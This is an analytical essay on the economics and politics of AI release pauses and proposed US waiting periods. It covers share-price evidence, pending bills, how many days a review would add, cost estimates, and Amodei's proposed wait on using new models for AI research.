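Economists use event studies to estimate how a piece of news changed a share price. They look at several months of prices to see how the share normally moves with the market. They then subtract the expected movement on the day of the news from the actual movement, and check whether the difference is larger than the share's usual daily swings.

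Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before 30 November, too few to establish what was normal. During those days they had fallen 24% from their first close to their lowest price, then risen by at least 10% in a single day. A gain of 16% was not unusual for a share that moved this much. Only about 980 million of roughly 18 billion shares had been sold to the public, so a modest number of buyers could raise the price a lot.

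Other news could also have attracted investors. Anthropic published research on encryption on the same Monday, and investors were still weighing its consequences on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) pointed out that the company was also about to join the Nasdaq 100, which forces index-tracking funds to buy its shares. OpenAI called for limits on AI the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which may have reassured investors that Anthropic's main rival would slow down too.

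The other news could have hidden a large loss. If it was worth a gain of 20% and the delay took away 4 points, closing prices would show only the net gain of 16%. At the price on 27 November, 4% of Anthropic's value was about $66 billion, or seven times six weeks of revenue at its November rate. Prices from the minutes after Amodei published the essay would be more useful, because less other news could have affected them.

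The market's reaction to the September essay is easier to study because chipmakers and cloud companies had long trading histories. Chip shares fell 5.9% on the first trading day after it appeared, while the S&P 500 fell about half a percent. Assuming chip shares normally move twice as much as the market, they should have fallen about 1%, so almost 5 percentage points are unexplained. The gains at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that morning fit Luria's view that a slowdown would leave the big spenders with more cash. But the essay was not the only bad news for chipmakers that day, and the chip index had fallen at least as far on 1 July, before the essay appeared.

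OpenAI has no listed shares, so the effect of its pauses could appear only in the share prices of its suppliers and partners. Nine days after the August announcement, Nvidia's shares jumped on its strong sales forecast, so any fear the pause caused among chip investors did not last.

The second pause's effect on share prices is much harder to isolate. OpenAI announced the pause on a Saturday and confirmed on the following Monday that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Technology shares were falling in a broad selloff around the same time, according to Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), and on the Tuesday Trump signed his accord with the AI companies. Even a large fall in Nvidia's shares over those days would therefore be weak evidence of the pause's effect.

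## The waiting periods proposed in Congress and what they would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic set the length of their own pauses in 2026 and could have ended them early. Some members of Congress want delays that developers can't cut short. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would have given a federal board access to frontier models 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it on 29 September, the day President Trump signed his voluntary accord with the AI companies.

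Three other proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, were still pending in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a waiting period that would apply to research instead of sales.

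| Proposal | What could hold a model back | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | 45 days of access for a federal board before release | Blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | A government order against a dangerous model | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | The need for approval before release | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | A government order, or a limit on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
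| Amodei's outline | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors | Published in an essay |

Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. That version would have imposed duties that grew with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

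Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to drug approval, because a developer would need the government's permission before releasing an advanced model. The cost to the developer depends mostly on how soon officials have to decide and what happens if they miss the deadline.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a leading developer released a model every two months, it would release about nine more before then.

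A fourth bill may come from the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests.

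Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Parekh notes that Democrats will then control both houses, so Cruz will no longer chair the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department.

### How many days a review adds

Warner's bill has a 45-day review window, but the added delay could be much shorter because the review can overlap with the developer's own testing and launch preparation. Suppose that work would keep a finished model from release for *L* days anyway, and a review of *R* days starts *s* days after the model is finished. The review ends on day *s* + *R*, so the added delay is *s* + *R* − *L* days, or zero if that number is negative.

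If *L* is 45 and *s* is 10, a 30-day review ends on day 40 and adds no delay. A 45-day review ends on day 55 and adds 10 days. A 90-day review ends on day 100 and adds 55 days, so doubling the review here makes the added delay five and a half times as long.

The cost of a waiting period therefore depends on *L*, which developers rarely publish. METR has seen some of the best evidence on how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, because the company gave it internal data in the fall of 2026. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but Congress needs to know *L* and can only guess at it.

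The periods for which outside testers had access to particular models give a rough minimum for how long testing takes. METR (2026) had 10 business days, or two calendar weeks, with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its evaluation. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, which must have taken time to produce. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. At the other extreme, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months because it thought the model was too dangerous.

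| Days the model would wait anyway (*L*) | 30-day review | 45-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (METR's time with Mythos 5.1) | 26 | 41 | 86 |
| 28 (METR's time with GPT-5) | 12 | 27 | 72 |
| 45 (the example above) | 0 | 10 | 55 |
| 120 (Mythos, held back by choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns show days of added delay, with *s* still at 10. An *L* of 14 is probably too low, since a developer normally does some testing before it gives outside testers access. But those testers sometimes get an unfinished version, as they did with GPT-4o, and then the finished model may wait less time than the access dates suggest. For an ordinary release, an *L* of three to six weeks seems reasonable as a guess, and Warner's 45 days would then add roughly two to five weeks.

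Shortening *s* is easier than lengthening *L*. With an *L* of 28 days, a 45-day review adds 17 days instead of 27 if reviewers start on the day the model is finished. If they start two weeks earlier, on a nearly finished version, it adds three days. Evaluators who already work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could start early without waiting for a handover. They would still have to repeat some tests on the final version.

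The review could also be shorter than 45 days. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, suggests a minimum of 20 business days (28 calendar days), the same as the European code of practice. A 90-day window, more than three times that minimum, might be justified for a model with a new kind of dangerous ability, but it would be hard to justify for every update.

The formula leaves out the time a developer spends fixing what the testers find. Testers could finish on time but find a serious flaw that takes a month to fix. It seems wrong to attribute that delay to testing, since the flaw was already there, but the developer's customers would still have to wait.

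### When releases become less frequent

A review that adds the same 10 days to every model delays each release but doesn't change the interval between releases, unless there are too few reviewers. Suppose five companies each release a model every 60 days, and each review occupies one team for 30 days. The five models need 150 team-days of work every 60 days, so the government needs 2.5 teams, or in practice three. Reviews of 45 days would need four teams, and reviews of 90 days would need eight.

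With only two teams, the government could finish four reviews in 60 days, but companies would submit five models in that time. If the law required a review before launch, each company could release a model only every 75 days on average. Although nobody in Congress had voted for a slowdown, the shortage of staff would cut the industry's rate of releases by a fifth.

Queues could still form with three teams, because developers tend to answer one another's launches with their own, as several did in the week of Astra's debut. If all five companies submitted a model on the same day, two of them would wait 30 days for a free team. For those two, *s* would rise from 10 to 40, and a 30-day review would add 25 days instead of none (with *L* at 45). A fourth team would cut the number of companies waiting to one, and would cost little compared with a late model.

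### Why a wait on research use is different

Amodei's outline for a federal law would require testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, and would let the government block training and internal use as well as releases. The newest part is a waiting period, which Lifland quotes in full. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

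The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear plant. He expects Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

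This wait need not delay a launch, because a developer could sell the model on the first day. But it can delay every later model. Suppose researchers need 60 days to build the next model with the newest model's help, or 72 days with the previous model's help. During a 60-day wait, they use the previous model and finish five sixths of the work. The last sixth takes 10 days with the newest model, so the interval between models grows from 60 days to 70.

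| Model | Release with no rule | With a review that adds 10 days | With a 60-day wait on research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 10 | Day 0 |
| Second | Day 60 | Day 70 | Day 70 |
| Third | Day 120 | Day 130 | Day 140 |
| Fourth | Day 180 | Day 190 | Day 210 |
| Seventh | Day 360 | Day 370 | Day 420 |

The seventh model comes 60 days late under the research wait and still only 10 days late under the review. The difference would be larger if each model helped its builders more. That help already seems substantial. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

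Forecasters who want a slowdown think the effect would be useful but modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers a later milestone, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The 126-day delay is only about twice the length of one wait because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is slightly behind the one awaiting release.

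Both estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, built by the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, but Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release ten updates, each 5% better than the last by some measure, and end up with a model 63% better than the original without any single step looking significant. To prevent this, the rule would need to compare each model with the last one that had completed the waiting period.

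Gould and Bostock estimate 37 days for the 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found that offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, and the actual delay would be shorter because research wouldn't stop completely during each wait.

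The rule would also be hard to enforce. A programmer might use the same coding assistant to fix a billing page and a training program, and some safety research also makes models more capable. An inspector would need to see the company's internal records to know whether it was complying, which is one reason Amodei also wants outside evaluators to have employee-like access.

A long review before public release, without any limit on internal use, could leave people outside the company knowing less about what its models can do while its research continues at full speed. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding models back from the public unless the developer also delays development and its own use of them. If a 90-day review started 10 days after staff got a model, they could use it for 100 days before the public saw it. If the company produced a new model every 60 days, staff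 would also have the next one by then.

### What the delay would cost

If a new model adds $6 billion a year to a developer's revenue, or about $16 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost the developer about $0.5 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the developer loses 30 days of full sales | $0.49bn |
| The review adds 10 days | $0.16bn |
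| The review adds 55 days | $0.90bn |
| Running the model costs half its revenue, and the computers do equally valuable work meanwhile | $0.25bn of profit |
| Sales build up steadily over a year and stop on a fixed date | $0.95bn |
| A tenth of the customers sign with a rival for a year | $1.1bn |
| Every rival waits too, so a year of sales simply starts and ends 30 days later | about $0.05bn |

In the row where sales build up steadily, if a rival's model will replace the product on a fixed date, a month's delay removes the last and best month of sales rather than the weak first one, which nearly doubles the loss. For the final row, I assume that money arriving a month late carries a cost of capital of 10% a year, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

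Even the highest of these losses, $0.5 billion, is only about 0.06% of the $828 billion that the five biggest spenders could invest in 2026. If five developers each released six such models a year and lost 30 days of full sales on every one, the total would be about $15 billion, or 1.8%. If they all waited equally, most of those sales would be delayed, not lost, and the cost would be nearer $1.5 billion.

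A wait on research use costs more as time passes because its delays accumulate. In the earlier schedule, a review that adds 10 days to each of seven models loses 70 days of sales by day 420. The research wait loses 10 days on the second model, 20 on the third and so on, for a total of 210. At $6 billion a year per model, the review loses $1.2 billion in sales and the research wait loses $3.5 billion. Opponents who worry about investment therefore have a better case against the research wait, since a data center's owner is relying on models several generations away. Supporters of that wait would answer that slower progress is its purpose.

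*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) compared young technology firms in Europe and the United States before and after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018. European firms afterward raised less money, in fewer rounds, relative to American ones. This is evidence that regulation can deter investors. But the privacy law imposed permanent duties on firms of every size, and some of the gap may be money that moved to the United States, which a rule that applied in both places wouldn't cause.

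In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) examine when the benefits of adopting a technology slowly outweigh the losses. In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers while using it, so it does best to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This result depends on people learning something during the delay, so a waiting period in which nobody tests the model would postpone its release without that benefit.

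### Objections from Cruz, the industry and smaller companies

Cruz has mainly objected to prior approval. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he asked Sam Altman how much a heavy-handed European system of prior approval would harm America's chances in the AI race, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The European Union doesn't approve frontier models before launch, but the objection would apply to the MONITOR Act. It applies much less to a review with a deadline, after which the developer may launch unless the government can show a serious danger.

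Cruz's position in 2026 was also less absolute than that exchange suggests. By September he was helping to negotiate a bill that included a power to block releases, though he said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law that narrow would not cover hacking, the ability that prompted both of the government's interventions in June.

The industry's most convincing complaint is about regulators' discretion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports a power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but in the same passage warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Amodei wants a well-defined process that avoids secret, arbitrary decisions. Lifland also supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring risk is so immature. Published thresholds, written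 reasons and a right to go to court would at least make those judgments less surprising to investors.

The federal bills also have opponents who aren't seeking faster releases. Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One of the main disputes is whether a federal law should override state laws. Amodei and Mowshowitz think states should be free to go further in most areas. If state rules began to conflict, that would be expensive for a company that wants one set of rules for the whole country.

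Smaller companies worry about costs that don't shrink with the size of the business. A start-up with expenses of $10 million a month would spend $15 million during a 45-day wait, and unlike OpenAI, it may have no older model to sell in the meantime. The usual response is to propose exempting such companies. The FRONTIER Act scales its duties to the developer's size, and Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

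Exemptions give companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied French labor rules that start at 50 employees. They found that firms just under the limit were noticeably less likely to innovate, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by almost 6%. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid some of this, since a small company with a harmless model could grow without becoming subject to the waiting period. A small company with a dangerous model would still have to wait, which would be hard on the company but sensible given the risk to the public.

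### Rivals outside the rule

A delay costs a developer much more when its competitors don't share it, as the $1.1 billion row in the table shows. Congress can make the large American developers wait together, and it can set conditions for foreign companies that sell AI services in the United States. But it can't make a laboratory in Hangzhou hold back a model or stop people abroad from downloading one.

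The effect of a delay on the American lead depends partly on the type of delay. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, a review that adds 10 days to every release reduces it by between 3% and 6%. That loss happens only once, because later models fall no further behind schedule. A wait imposed on research keeps reducing the lead. The 126 days in Gould and Bostock's estimate would reduce it by between a third and two thirds if Chinese developers continued at their previous pace.

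The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies copy from American models. A Chinese developer that trains its next model partly on an American model's answers can't start until it has access to that model. This argument is strongest for a rule that delays releases. Under Amodei's wait, a company could sell a model immediately while its own researchers were still barred from using it to build the next one, so a foreign developer that got access through an intermediary could start using the model for research the same day.

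Amodei's answer is to slow China, mainly through tighter export controls on chips. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells those chips, has opposed Amodei on both China and open models. Export controls would do more to preserve a lead during a long slowdown than during a 30-day review, which hardly needs them. They can fail because of smuggling or better Chinese chips, so a law that relied on them would need a way to shorten the wait if the lead shrank quickly.

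Open models are harder to fit into either kind of rule. Nobody can recall weights once a developer publishes them, so testers have a stronger reason to see an open model before release than a closed one. A 60-day wait before research use would also delay the release of open models, because developers can't stop everyone from using published weights for research. The only reliable way to comply would be to keep the weights private for the full 60 days. American open developers would then wait two months for each major release while DeepSeek and Alibaba published theirs at once, and many of the American developers' users could switch with a single download.

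A rule that binds only some developers can still reduce the danger, as it did in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, but only if the other developers expect the rule to last. A Chinese developer that expected Congress to drop the waiting period within a year would have good reason to use that year to catch up.
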